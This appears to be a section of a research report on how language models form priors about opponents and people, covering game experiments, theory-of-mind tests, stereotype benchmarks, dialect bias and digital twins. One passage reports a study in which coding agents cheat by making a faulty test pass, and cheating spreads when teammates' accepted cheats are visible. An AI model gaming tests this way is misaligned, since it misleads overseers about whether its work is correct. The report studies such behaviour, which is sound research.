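*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) studies the same problem in language models, which have to work with an unknown partner through ordinary conversation, without shared training or an agreed protocol. Unlike ToMnet, these models can ask a partner what it is trying to do and use the answer as evidence.

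## Language models facing opponents labelled human or AI

When a language model plays a game against strangers, its only information about them may be a word or two in its instructions. Changing "humans" to "AI models" can change how it plays, so games are a convenient way to find out which priors a model attaches to each label.

The clearest example is the game "guess two thirds of the average". Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average of all the numbers wins. If the others pick at random, they will average about 50, so the best guess is 33. If they have worked that out and all guess 33, the best guess is 22, and if they have worked that out too, it is 15. A player who thinks k steps beyond random picking guesses

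50 × (2/3)^k

which gets ever closer to 0. When everyone guesses 0, nobody can do better by changing only their own guess, which is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. But 0 wins only if the others also reason nearly that far. Among people who average 37, the winning number is about 25, and a player who guesses 0 on theoretical grounds loses. A good guess is therefore a prediction about the other players.

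### One game, three labels

In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play this game. Each model answered 50 times under each of three labels, for a total of 4,200 trials. The prompts differed only in whether they called the opponents "humans", "other AI models" or "AI models like you". No real opponents played, so the label was the only evidence a model had about the opponents.

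In 21 of the 28 models (75%), the guesses changed with the label in the way Kim was looking for. These are the median guesses of those 21:

| Opponents | Median guess |
|---|---|
| Humans | 20 |
| Other AI models | 0 |
| AI models like you | 0 |

Twelve of the 21 usually guessed 0 against AI models. The other nine lowered their guesses less. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, went from 20 to 9. Most of the remaining seven were older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually guessed 50 whatever the label.

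Kim's count slightly understates how many models used the label. Two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash also guessed significantly lower against AI models than against humans. Kim left them out because their median guess rose again when the opponents were "like you". With them included, 23 of the 28 models treated humans and AI models differently.

### Self-awareness or a prior

Kim calls this pattern self-awareness, defined as the ability to change strategy depending on the type of opponent. Kim concludes that the models rank themselves as most rational, other AI models next, and humans last. The definition covers only behaviour, and Kim does not claim that the models are conscious.

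A model could produce most of Kim's result without representing itself. It would need only two category-based priors, that people stop after a step or two of reasoning and that AI models reason all the way to 0. A two-line program that guesses 20 for "humans" and 0 for any label containing "AI" would pass Kim's test. Kim acknowledges that the gap between humans and AI models may reflect a "general stereotype", and treats the further effect of the words "like you" as the sign of self-modelling.

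Replacing human opponents with AI models lowered the median guess by an average of 15.6 points across the 21 models, and adding "like you" lowered it by only another 1.15. Adding the phrase did not change the median in 13 of the 21. Kim answers that most of these were already at 0 and could go no lower, and that the mean guess fell in 20 of the 21. The phrase evidently had some effect, but it may have worked as another label, suggesting recent and capable opponents instead of a mixture of good and bad ones. A model that really reasoned about copies of itself might also conclude that they would all pick about the same number and tie, so 0 would be no better than 40.

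The wording of the prompts raises other doubts. The prompt in Kim's methods section has "other AI models", but the results section has "advanced AI models", which would hint more strongly at a low guess. The prompts also leave out the number of players. With two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the best guess against anybody and the label should make no difference.

### Are the priors accurate?

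A guess of 20 is right if the other players average 30. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, puts people's first guesses in the original experiments near 37, so people do not reason quite that far. The models' prior about humans was therefore roughly right and, if anything, too generous. This fits poorly with Kim's warning that such models hold "strong priors about human inferiority" in strategic reasoning.

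The prior about AI models is right in direction but too extreme. Teo cites an earlier experiment in which models guessed about 18, half the human figure but well above 0. In Kim's own data, if all 28 models had played one another, each guessing as it did against "other AI models", their average would have been 8.6 and the winning number 5.8. A guess of 0 would have lost to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which averaged 5.3. The prior does suit the twelve models that usually guess 0, because if only they had played, the winning number would have been about 1 and 0 would have been a good guess.

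*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in the game against real human guesses recorded on an online platform for economics experiments. The best models, including GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, won 17% of their sessions. The newer reasoning models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol won 8% and 10%. The 17% figure is hard to judge alone, since a player in a group of six would win about that often by luck, but the ranking is informative. Reasoning more steps ahead doesn't help against opponents who reason fewer steps, though the benchmark does not establish that this is why the newer models won less often.

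The spread of a prior matters as well as its centre, because a prior that is too narrow leaves too little room for atypical individuals. Across nine prediction tasks, the standard deviation of predictions by the leading general-purpose models in the same benchmark was only 53% to 70% of that among people, so the models underestimated how much people differ.

The rule that AI opponents are more rational also fails for games in general. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) collects fifteen studies that compare models with people. Models tend to guess lower in the averaging game, but they also share money more equally and cooperate more. One of the studies used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared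 with 37% for people, so a player who expected it to follow the equilibrium and defect would usually have been wrong.

Models from three developers also played this game differently, so no single prior for "AI opponent" would have fitted them all. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered several small commercial models in seven tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the most willing to resume cooperation after an opponent exploited it.

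People sometimes outplayed the models. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) reports tournaments in which each player divided 100 campaign trips among nine states, and whoever made more trips to a state won it. In the final tournament, 207 human strategies played against 207 strategies from 26 models, and people took all of the top ten places. The best strategies concentrated on five states and sent a few trips to each of the other four. About 27% of the models' strategies were of the simplest kind, such as an almost even split, compared with 7% of the people's. Scores varied far more between models than between the two groups. Out of 413 possible points, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294 and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 67. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so the human lead may not have lasted.

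People also respond to these labels, but not consistently. Dagaev and colleagues found that participants barely changed their strategies when language models joined the tournament. Teo's survey cites an experiment in which people playing the averaging game chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people.

### Updating on the opponent's moves

A poor prior does little harm in a long game if the player learns from what the opponent does. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for where this learning fails in three models whose internal activity can be inspected: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

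In the simplest game, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose A or B, and the opponent picks A with a fixed probability hidden from the model. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity just before each choice and trained simple linear predictors, called probes, to recover the hidden fact about the opponent from this activity. They also asked the model directly. In four of five tasks across three games, the probe was more accurate than the model's answer, so the network's activity often contained more information about the opponent than its answers did.

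The first weakness appeared when identifying the opponent took several steps. Each opponent belonged to one of two types, so guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy with the larger models was above 75% when the types differed only in how often they chose A, but fell below 65% when each type behaved differently in "blue" and "red" rounds. Accuracy was sometimes close to chance when the model had to work out each type's behaviour from its payoffs.

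Llama's updating also weakened as the game went on. The researchers compared the shifts in the probe's odds between the two types with the shifts that Bayes' rule requires. Llama's shifts were about the right size early in the game but too small later, the same error as counting a factor of five as its square root in the cyclist example. By round 10 of the A-or-B game, the correlation between actual and correct shifts was less than half its starting value. An opponent who changes tactics late would therefore influence the estimate less than one who shows its habits at the start.

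The third gap was between estimate and action. In about 95% of the A-or-B games, the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's play. Llama's choices achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play. In the terms used for the Uber crash, the system had much of the individuating evidence, but that evidence had too little effect on what it did.

These results call for caution because a probe shows only that information is present in the network, which may not use it as a belief. The prompt also required a single letter with no explanation, so the models could not reason in writing before choosing.

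Teo found a lack of updating in how Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters played a repeated game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and every token put into a common pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. A player therefore earns more by keeping their tokens, although the group earns more if everyone contributes. People start by giving about half and give less as the rounds pass. The models' contributions stayed level or rose at every model size, and did not drop even when the models were told in the prompt that it was the last round. Teo attributes this to a model retrieving a depth of reasoning for the category of game and keeping it, without revising its view of the other players.

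Stronger models can do much better when the opponent has a pattern to find. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from Google and OpenAI with 411 people at rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 programs with an exploitable habit, such as usually playing whatever would have beaten the opponent's previous move. The most capable models won more often than people did. The researchers then used an automated search to find short programs that predicted each player's choices. The best program for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more elaborate record of the opponent than the best one for people.

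So not all language models have this weakness. However, the setting made prediction easier, because a rule-following program gives hundreds of clean observations of the same habit. People are harder to predict. When Huang and colleagues gave models a person's earlier rounds in an economic game and asked them to predict the next one, even the best model was off by an average of 17.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

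### Training a model to infer the type

Developers can also train the updating step directly. *EpiAgent* (October 2026) does this with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in a bargaining game and a simplified form of poker. Each player has a hidden persona that shapes its style of play, one of three in bargaining and one of four in poker. Before every move, the model infers the opponent's persona from the moves so far, then chooses an action that suits that persona. This is close to planning with a list of hypothesised types, except that a language model does both the inferring and the planning.

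Training rewards the model according to how probable the opponent's next response was under the persona the model had inferred. This probability is the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Training does not reveal the true persona.

To measure how much inferring the persona helped, the researchers replaced the inferred persona with a random one or the true one, leaving the trained model unchanged. In one of the two bargaining roles, the average reward was 0.01 with a random persona, 0.16 with the inferred one and 0.20 with the true one. In poker, the corresponding averages were 0.05, 0.18 and 0.23. In the other bargaining role, inference achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain.

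The list of personas contains every type the model will meet, so the experiment does not test what happens when the true type is missing. The reward is also based on the model's own predictions of how an opponent with a given persona would respond. These predictions work well in training because the model is playing against itself, but a person with the same persona might respond quite differently.

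### The same model in different company

*EpiAgent* keeps an opponent's persona fixed for the whole game, but a language model's behaviour can change with its recent input. Even a model's exact name may therefore be too coarse a label for predicting what it will do.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming tasks in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Agents had instructions not to write code specially to pass the tests, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer it expected. In the team conditions, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check marked "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

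All the agents in this table ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Situation | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Team record empty, agents told that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only teammates' honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |

A developer who tested this model by itself would have estimated a 7% chance of cheating. That estimate would have been sound for agents working alone but wrong by a factor of 13 for an agent whose teammate had cheated and got away with it. More tests of the agent by itself would not have helped, because the developer lacked information about what the agent would see later.

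The "accepted" mark may act as permission, or the teammate's code may show how to pass an otherwise impossible test. Vaid found support for both explanations. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when it was marked as accepted in the record than when it was marked as rejected. But 34% still cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected, so knowing a method was enough for some agents.

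The effect also lasted within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. For prediction, the relevant individual here seems to be the running conversation and its contents, more than the model behind it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, so someone overseeing such a team could predict cheating much better from a neighbour's last submission than from the model's name.

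One model, Claude Opus 5.5, could be predicted from its name alone, since it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. Predictions based only on its maker would have been less reliable. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model from the same company, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

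## Theory-of-mind tests and stereotypes in language models

In games, a word or two about the opponent can change a language model's prediction of what the opponent will do. To test how models predict people more generally, researchers mostly use short stories borrowed from child psychology.

In one such story, a variant of the Sally-Anne false-belief test, Adu puts a flower in a chest and goes to school. While he is out, Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. The model has to predict that Adu will look in the chest when he comes home.

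The story includes nothing about Adu except what he saw. It omits his age, whether he is forgetful, and whether Lin has played this trick on him before. A model can therefore pass by predicting what anyone would do in his place, which requires only a good prior for the label "person".

### From GPT-4 to current models

Early results on theory-of-mind tests were mixed. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that GPT-4 solved about as many of forty newly written false-belief stories as six-year-olds do. Small changes to a story could still make models of that time fail. In one standard story, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that the person could see the popcorn.

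The standard stories have since become too easy. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, January 2026) reported perfect scores on the basic test for GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. The models also did well on most of the altered stories, but nearly all of them failed two kinds. In one, Adu leaves the flower on the chest, and Lin moves it to the suitcase. Claude identified this in its reasoning as a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. The researchers counted this as wrong, apparently because a flower lying on a suitcase is in plain view when he walks in.

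The researchers think the models fail here because they can't picture the room. The models may instead recognise the type of story and predict its usual ending, which would be a category-based prior about stories. Another example fits this explanation better. Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. With its reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. It corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

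Harder tests nest one belief inside another, as in "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched the cake's last move together, this is no harder than asking where the cake is. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts the separate events a reader must keep track of to answer such questions. In one older benchmark, only 2.5% of the questions with four layers of belief needed four separate events. The researchers then wrote questions in which every layer depends on a different event. When they had to answer directly, four current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% correct with one layer and 20.0% with four. People who could not reread the story got 6.7% of the four-layer questions right.

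Models can also use false beliefs to plan. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models and people could bring about a belief in someone else by acting. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the false-belief tasks, people in about 55%, and Claude Opus 4.1 in about 36%.

These tests all measure how well a model keeps track of who saw what. They provide little evidence of how it would predict the behavior of someone who differs from most people, or someone it knows to belong to a particular group.

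### MIST: stereotypes as a failure of theory of mind

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIST* that inferring what a person thinks or intends requires evidence about that person. On their account, a model that relies on the traits of the person's group instead has failed at theory of mind. In this report's terms, the model has replaced individuating evidence with a category-based prior.

Their benchmark measures stereotypes on three dimensions from social psychology: competence (how capable people seem), sociability (how warm and outgoing) and morality (how honest and reliable). Models often refuse direct questions about groups or give socially acceptable answers, so the researchers use two indirect tasks.

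In the word association task, a model gets ten words, five positive and five negative, and must assign each to one of two group words. For sociability, the words might include "outgoing" and "withdrawn", and the group words might be "young" and "old". For ethnic groups, first names such as Ethan and Kwame stand in for the group. The researchers call one group in each pair advantaged and the other disadvantaged, and calculate

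bias = (positive share of the advantaged group's words) + (negative share of the disadvantaged group's words) − 1

If "young" gets four positive words and one negative, and "old" gets the reverse, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype completely, and −1 means it reversed the stereotype completely.

Each model received 1,500 of these lists per dimension. Average scores were as follows:

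| Model | Competence | Sociability | Morality | Usable answers per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.01 | 0.42 | −0.01 | 1,465 to 1,482 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.06 | 0.37 | −0.01 | 1,351 to 1,398 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 1,160 to 1,256 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.25 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 129 to 183 |
| GPT-4o | −0.07 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 382 to 419 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 78 to 113 |
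| Llama 3 70B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 1,095 to 1,156 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 17 to 42 |

The clearest result is for sociability, where every model gave the advantaged groups more of the outgoing words. (The paper's text puts Claude's sociability score close to zero, but its table lists it as the highest of the eight.) Li and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to call all sorts of groups sociable. The score can't show that, because the model has to assign every word to one group or the other.

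The competence scores are averages of very uneven answers, so a score near zero doesn't mean the individual answers were balanced. Claude's average was about zero on a scale from −1 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.93, so most of its answers must have been close to one end or the other. It usually gave nearly all the flattering words to one group and nearly all the unflattering ones to the other, and it favored the advantaged group only about half the time. The averages also depend on which groups the benchmark treats as advantaged. It counts women as advantaged, and men and transgender people as disadvantaged, so a model that associates competence with men more than with women gets a lower bias score.

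In the other task, the model is asked to think of a group word, describe a neutral object such as a bridge or a lamp, and quickly judge whether the description was more "comedy" or "tragedy". The group made little difference. Claude chose comedy 77.7% of the time after advantaged groups and 78.0% after disadvantaged ones. DeepSeek-R1 chose tragedy 73.5% of the time after advantaged groups and 78.8% after disadvantaged ones. Li and colleagues treat the second figure as a sign of bias, but the first is nearly as high. GPT-4 Turbo had the largest gap, with 53% comedy against 45%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 have identical figures to three decimal places in all six columns, which is probably a mistake in the table.

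### Would the model misjudge a described person?

*MIST* doesn't show whether a model lets group traits replace evidence about an individual, because neither task describes a person. The word task measures something like P(trait | label), whereas a misjudgement of a particular person depends on P(trait | label, evidence).

A high score on a word-association test doesn't imply a large error in judgements about individuals. Suppose a model assigns members of one group a 51% chance of being competent and members of another group 49%. If it must choose a group for every word and always picks the likelier one, it will get the maximum bias score of 1. Now suppose it is given the same description of one person from each group, and the description is five times as likely to be true of a competent person as of an incompetent one. The probabilities become 84% and 83%, so the group label has almost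 no effect on the judgement.

Conversely, a model could use perfectly balanced language across groups and still ignore what it reads about an individual. A test for this would have to vary the label while keeping the description the same, vary the description while keeping the label the same, and compare how much each change shifts the prediction.

### Inferring what someone wants and predicting what they do

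Evidence about a person is useful only if the model can infer from it what the person wants or believes, and then use that to predict what they will do. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues tested both steps in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (February 2026).

In their main task, a man called Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside but has a belief about what each one holds, and he may like both fruits or dislike one of them. The researchers asked GPT-4o to predict which container he would open, using all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and preferences. The sensible prediction is the box, unless he thinks it contains only the fruit he dislikes. GPT-4o's answers agreed best with a model of human reasoning that combines beliefs, desires and effort. The box is the right answer 85%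 of the time, but GPT-4o did not just choose it every time.

The researchers then moved the same puzzle to a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, each is an action film, a romance or both, and waiting replaces walking. Every combination has an exact counterpart in the fruit version, so a language model that had understood the first puzzle should give matching answers in the second. GPT-4o's predictions again agreed best with the model of human reasoning, but less closely than before. The correlation between its predictions in the two versions was only 0.48 (1 would be a perfect match).

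They also reversed the task, giving GPT-4o the action and asking what the character believed or wanted. Its inferences about beliefs matched fairly well across the two versions, with a correlation of 0.78, but the correlation for desires was 0.18.

The last check used one version at a time. If GPT-4o infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he dislikes apples, it should predict that a Jason who dislikes apples, with the same beliefs, will walk to the basket. Bayes' rule guarantees this agreement because it uses the same likelihood in both directions. GPT-4o often failed the check, even when the researchers accepted any desire or belief that would have led it to predict the right action.

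This matters most for atypical individuals. A model can predict what a typical person will do from the prior alone, but if Jason has unusual tastes, it must learn them from what he does and use them to predict his next choice.

The researchers tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. Their standard was near-perfect consistency, and they didn't report how close people come to it. Newer models may do better, but the problem is not unique to GPT-4o. *DialToM* (2026) reports that on two benchmarks published that year, leading models could track what characters knew or wanted but failed to use it when predicting behaviour.

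### Labels inferred from dialect

A model may apply a label to a person based on how they write, even if nobody has given it that label. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, wrote 15 sentences in Standard American English and African American English. For example, "I am exhausted after working all day" became "I be tired as hell after workin all day". They asked three small models to describe the writer but did not mention race.

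Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the largest differences between dialects. Choosing adjectives from a short list, it called the writer lazy for 3 of the standard sentences and 10 of the African American ones. Choosing between software engineer and janitor, it picked janitor for 8 of the standard sentences and 14 of the African American ones. It also suggested names such as Deshawn and Jamal only for the African American versions. Llama 3.2 also chose "lazy" more often for these versions, but its job choices differed only slightly between dialects, and Phi-4 Mini's did not differ. All three models nearly always answered that the writer was unlikely to get into trouble, whatever the dialect.

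This design comes closer to the test that *MIST* lacks, since the message stays roughly the same and only the cue to the writer's group changes. But one sentence about being tired gives almost no evidence of the writer's job, so the answer has to come mostly from the prior. Some of the pairs are also poorly matched. "Tired as hell" is cruder than "exhausted" in any dialect, and several pairs differ by little more than a missing "g". Ullasci and colleagues describe the study as exploratory.

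The researchers tried to reduce the differences between the two dialects by changing the instructions. Another language model rated every answer for bias from 1 to 10, and they compared the average ratings for each dialect. Telling the models to reason step by step about whether dialect was influencing them cut the gap from 2.03 to 0.68 for Claude but widened it from 1.19 to 1.95 for Llama. A separate round of criticism and revision worked better, leaving gaps of 0.38 for Claude, 0.51 for Llama and almost nothing for Phi.

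Larger models make similar inferences in Dutch. Straattaal ("street language") developed among young people in Dutch cities and borrows words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) gave seven models lists of Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents, and asked them to assign each word to one of two first names, one of which suggested a migration background. On the same −1 to 1 scale as in *MIST*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, but Qwen3 30B scored 0.05.

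The association partly reflects knowledge, since Straattaal did emerge from contact with migrants' languages and a model that has learned this will make the same pairings. But the models also exaggerated the class difference between Straattaal and standard Dutch. When Oldenhof and colleagues asked 83 Dutch speakers to rate the social class of each on a 100-point scale, the ratings differed by 36 points on average. For six of the seven models, the difference was between 40 and 52 points.

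Oldenhof and colleagues also gave the word test to 40 people. In 100 of 160 attempts, participants assigned every Straattaal word to the name with a migration background and every standard word to the other name. The researchers suspect that these participants noticed the two categories and sorted the words by category instead of judging each one. A test of this kind may therefore measure how well someone recognises the intended pattern rather than an automatic bias. The all-or-nothing answers in *MIST* could have the same explanation.

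Some evidence suggests that language models' stereotypes affect their decisions. Oldenhof and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models linked speakers of German dialects with traits such as being uneducated or careless, and these associations influenced simulated hiring.

Stereotypes may also affect how a chatbot treats its user. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, had three small open models write messages from imaginary users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". They then trained probes to recover the traits from each model's internal activity while it read the messages. The probes could usually tell a warm writer from a cold one and a competent writer from an incompetent one. When asked directly for their impression of the user, the models tended to give a flattering answer regardless of the message. The impressions that the probes found also predicted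 the quality of the models' replies to real users and how much the models hedged. This is a correlation, so the wording of a message may have influenced both the impression and the reply.

### Characters who reason differently

Psychologists designed the false-belief test for children, and the youngest usually fail it. If Lin's three-year-old brother watches her move the flower and is asked where Adu will look, he may well say "the suitcase". To predict that answer, a model has to expect him to get it wrong. Tests with characters who reason in unusual ways are rare, and the closest ones mostly examine how a model plays such a character.

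Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, had GPT-4o-mini play four people working on a task together. They labeled one character autistic in each simulation, ran 30 simulations for each choice of character, and interviewed all four characters afterwards. The model described the autistic character as struggling and in need of accommodation, and made the others responsible for providing it.

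Park and colleagues contrast this with the "double empathy problem", the idea that misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people go both ways. They cite research finding that non-autistic people have trouble reading autistic people's expressions and intentions. The simulations show the model's prior for "autistic", but not how well the model would predict what a particular autistic person would do, because the researchers did not compare the characters with real people.

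The most precise test uses school pupils who make systematic errors. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will calculate 82 − 25 as 63 instead of 57. This pupil is wrong but predictable, and should give 61 − 34 as 33. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, told seven models to play a pupil who had given a wrong answer of this sort, then gave them one of three kinds of feedback. It either addressed the real misconception, addressed a different one, or just said that the answer was wrong. A pupil who really held the misconception should mostly change the answer in the first case only. The score is

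score = T − (M + G)/2

where T, M and G are the shares of correct answers after targeted, mistaken and general feedback. On arithmetic problems, three of the models did as follows:

| Model | Targeted | Mistaken | General | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

The models dropped the pupil's misconception after almost any correction and solved the problem themselves. Models that were better at solving problems generally scored lower. Several could explain the misconception convincingly beforehand, so they had identified how the pupil was thinking but did not keep to it. Muchovej and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-4o between inferring a mental state and predicting an action.

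Do and colleagues had no real pupils for comparison, and some children would surely find their mistake after hearing only that their answer was wrong. Still, a teacher who practises on these simulated pupils would get the impression that any feedback works.

Training helps considerably. Do and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of pupils who change their minds only for the right reason, and its score on arithmetic rose by 0.56. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, trained models on artificial examples that link wrong answers to the misconceptions behind them. Their models became better at producing the wrong answer that a given misconception leads to, and at inferring the misconception from a wrong answer, an inference needed to predict an individual pupil.

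## Digital twins: predicting 1,784 people from their own past answers

A model that can infer a pupil's misconception from earlier answers can predict that pupil's next mistake. A digital twin applies the same idea to a whole person. It is a language model that is given one real person's data and must answer new questions as that person would. Companies and social scientists hope to use twins for surveys and experiments that would be slow or expensive with real people.

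Digital twins let researchers measure how much a type label helps predict a person's answers. Researchers can build one twin from a person's demographics and another from everything the person has told them, then compare both with the person's real answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) did this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* with 1,784 Americans, who had already spent about two and a half hours on average answering more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning skills and economic preferences.

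In the spring of 2025, these people took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers had preregistered the studies, recording in advance what they would measure. GPT-4.1 then acted as each participant's twin and answered the same questions.

### What 500 answers added

The study scores each answer by how close the twin came:

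accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The second measure is correlation, calculated for each outcome across all participants. It is high if the twins of people who gave higher answers than others also gave higher answers than other twins.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average miss on a 7-point scale | Correlation |
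|---|---|---|---|
| None, random answers without a model | 0.629 | 2.2 points | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 1.6 points | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 1.5 points | 0.145 |
| All data | 0.748 | 1.5 points | 0.197 |

The digital twins had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. Most of the improvement came from the model's general knowledge of how people respond. Demographic facts added 0.012, and all of a person's other answers together added 0.002, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

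The full data did more for the correlation, although Peng and colleagues call 0.197 modest and compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. (The model with no personal data scored above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

### Right order, wrong answers

It seems odd that better ranking should leave accuracy almost unchanged. The paper explains this with two people of similar demographics who rate how far they feel a lack of control, on a scale from 1 to 7:

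| | Real answer | Twin with demographics only | Twin with all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Second person | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Both kinds of twin miss by one point each time, so they are equally accurate. But the demographic twins give the same answer for both people, while the full twins correctly place the second person two points above the first. For the real outcome behind this example, the full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but the accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

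The full twins' error in the table is easy to correct because every answer is one point too high. A researcher could estimate the difference by asking a few real people, then subtract it. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tried this kind of correction on personality questions. It removed most of the difference between the average scores of people and twins but hardly changed the correlations on individual questions, since shifting everyone's answers by the same amount doesn't change their order.

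There is also a mathematical reason why weak correlations do little for accuracy. If a prediction has a correlation r with the truth and makes the best possible use of it, the typical error is

error = √(1 − r²) × error from giving everyone the average

A correlation of 0.145 leaves 98.9% of the error and 0.197 leaves 98.0%, so going from the first to the second should reduce the error by about 1%. The demographic twins' average error was 0.254, and 1% less is about 0.252, which corresponds to the study's accuracy of 0.748. The match is partly luck, since the formula uses squared errors and ideal predictions, but it shows how little improvement to expect. A correlation of 0.6 would cut the error by 20%.

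### Is the model ignoring the data?

Peng and colleagues describe the language model as a prior over how someone might answer, and the twin as the posterior after the model receives the person's data. They think the prior keeps too much weight, so the twins' answers are "overly 'shrunk' towards a base model". This is the same kind of shrinkage as in the baseball example, except that the answers are pulled towards the model's default answer, which may not be the true average of any group.

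The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The full twins' answers were also closer to those of other simulations than to those of the people they represented. With every scale converted to run from 0 to 1, they differed on average by 0.132 from the demographic twins' answers, 0.175 from the answers of the model without personal data, and 0.252 from the real person's answers.

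A good forecast should vary less than the thing it predicts, so low variation is weaker evidence than it looks. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the data correlate at 0.2 with the answers, the most accurate predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3. A twin whose answers varied as much as people's would make larger errors about individuals. But a researcher who wants a realistic sample of the public needs the full variation, and the same twin cannot serve both purposes equally well when the data only weakly predict the answers.

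The distances have a similar problem. The full twins and the demographic twins ran on the same model and received the same 14 facts, so they would tend to make the same mistakes. People are also inconsistent. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier test in which the twins were 72% accurate. That was 88% of people's accuracy in repeating their own answers, which was therefore about 82%. If the new questions were similar, a person's second answer would differ from her first by about 0.18, slightly more than the distance between her twin and the model that knew nothing about her.

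A comparison with conventional machine learning helps show whether the twins' accuracy was limited by too little information in the personal data or by a failure to use it. The researchers trained XGBoost on the same data, together with other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Even with 650 people to learn from, its average correlation stayed below 0.29. The best version of the twins, which always gave the model's most probable answer, reached 0.232 without seeing anyone's answer to the question.

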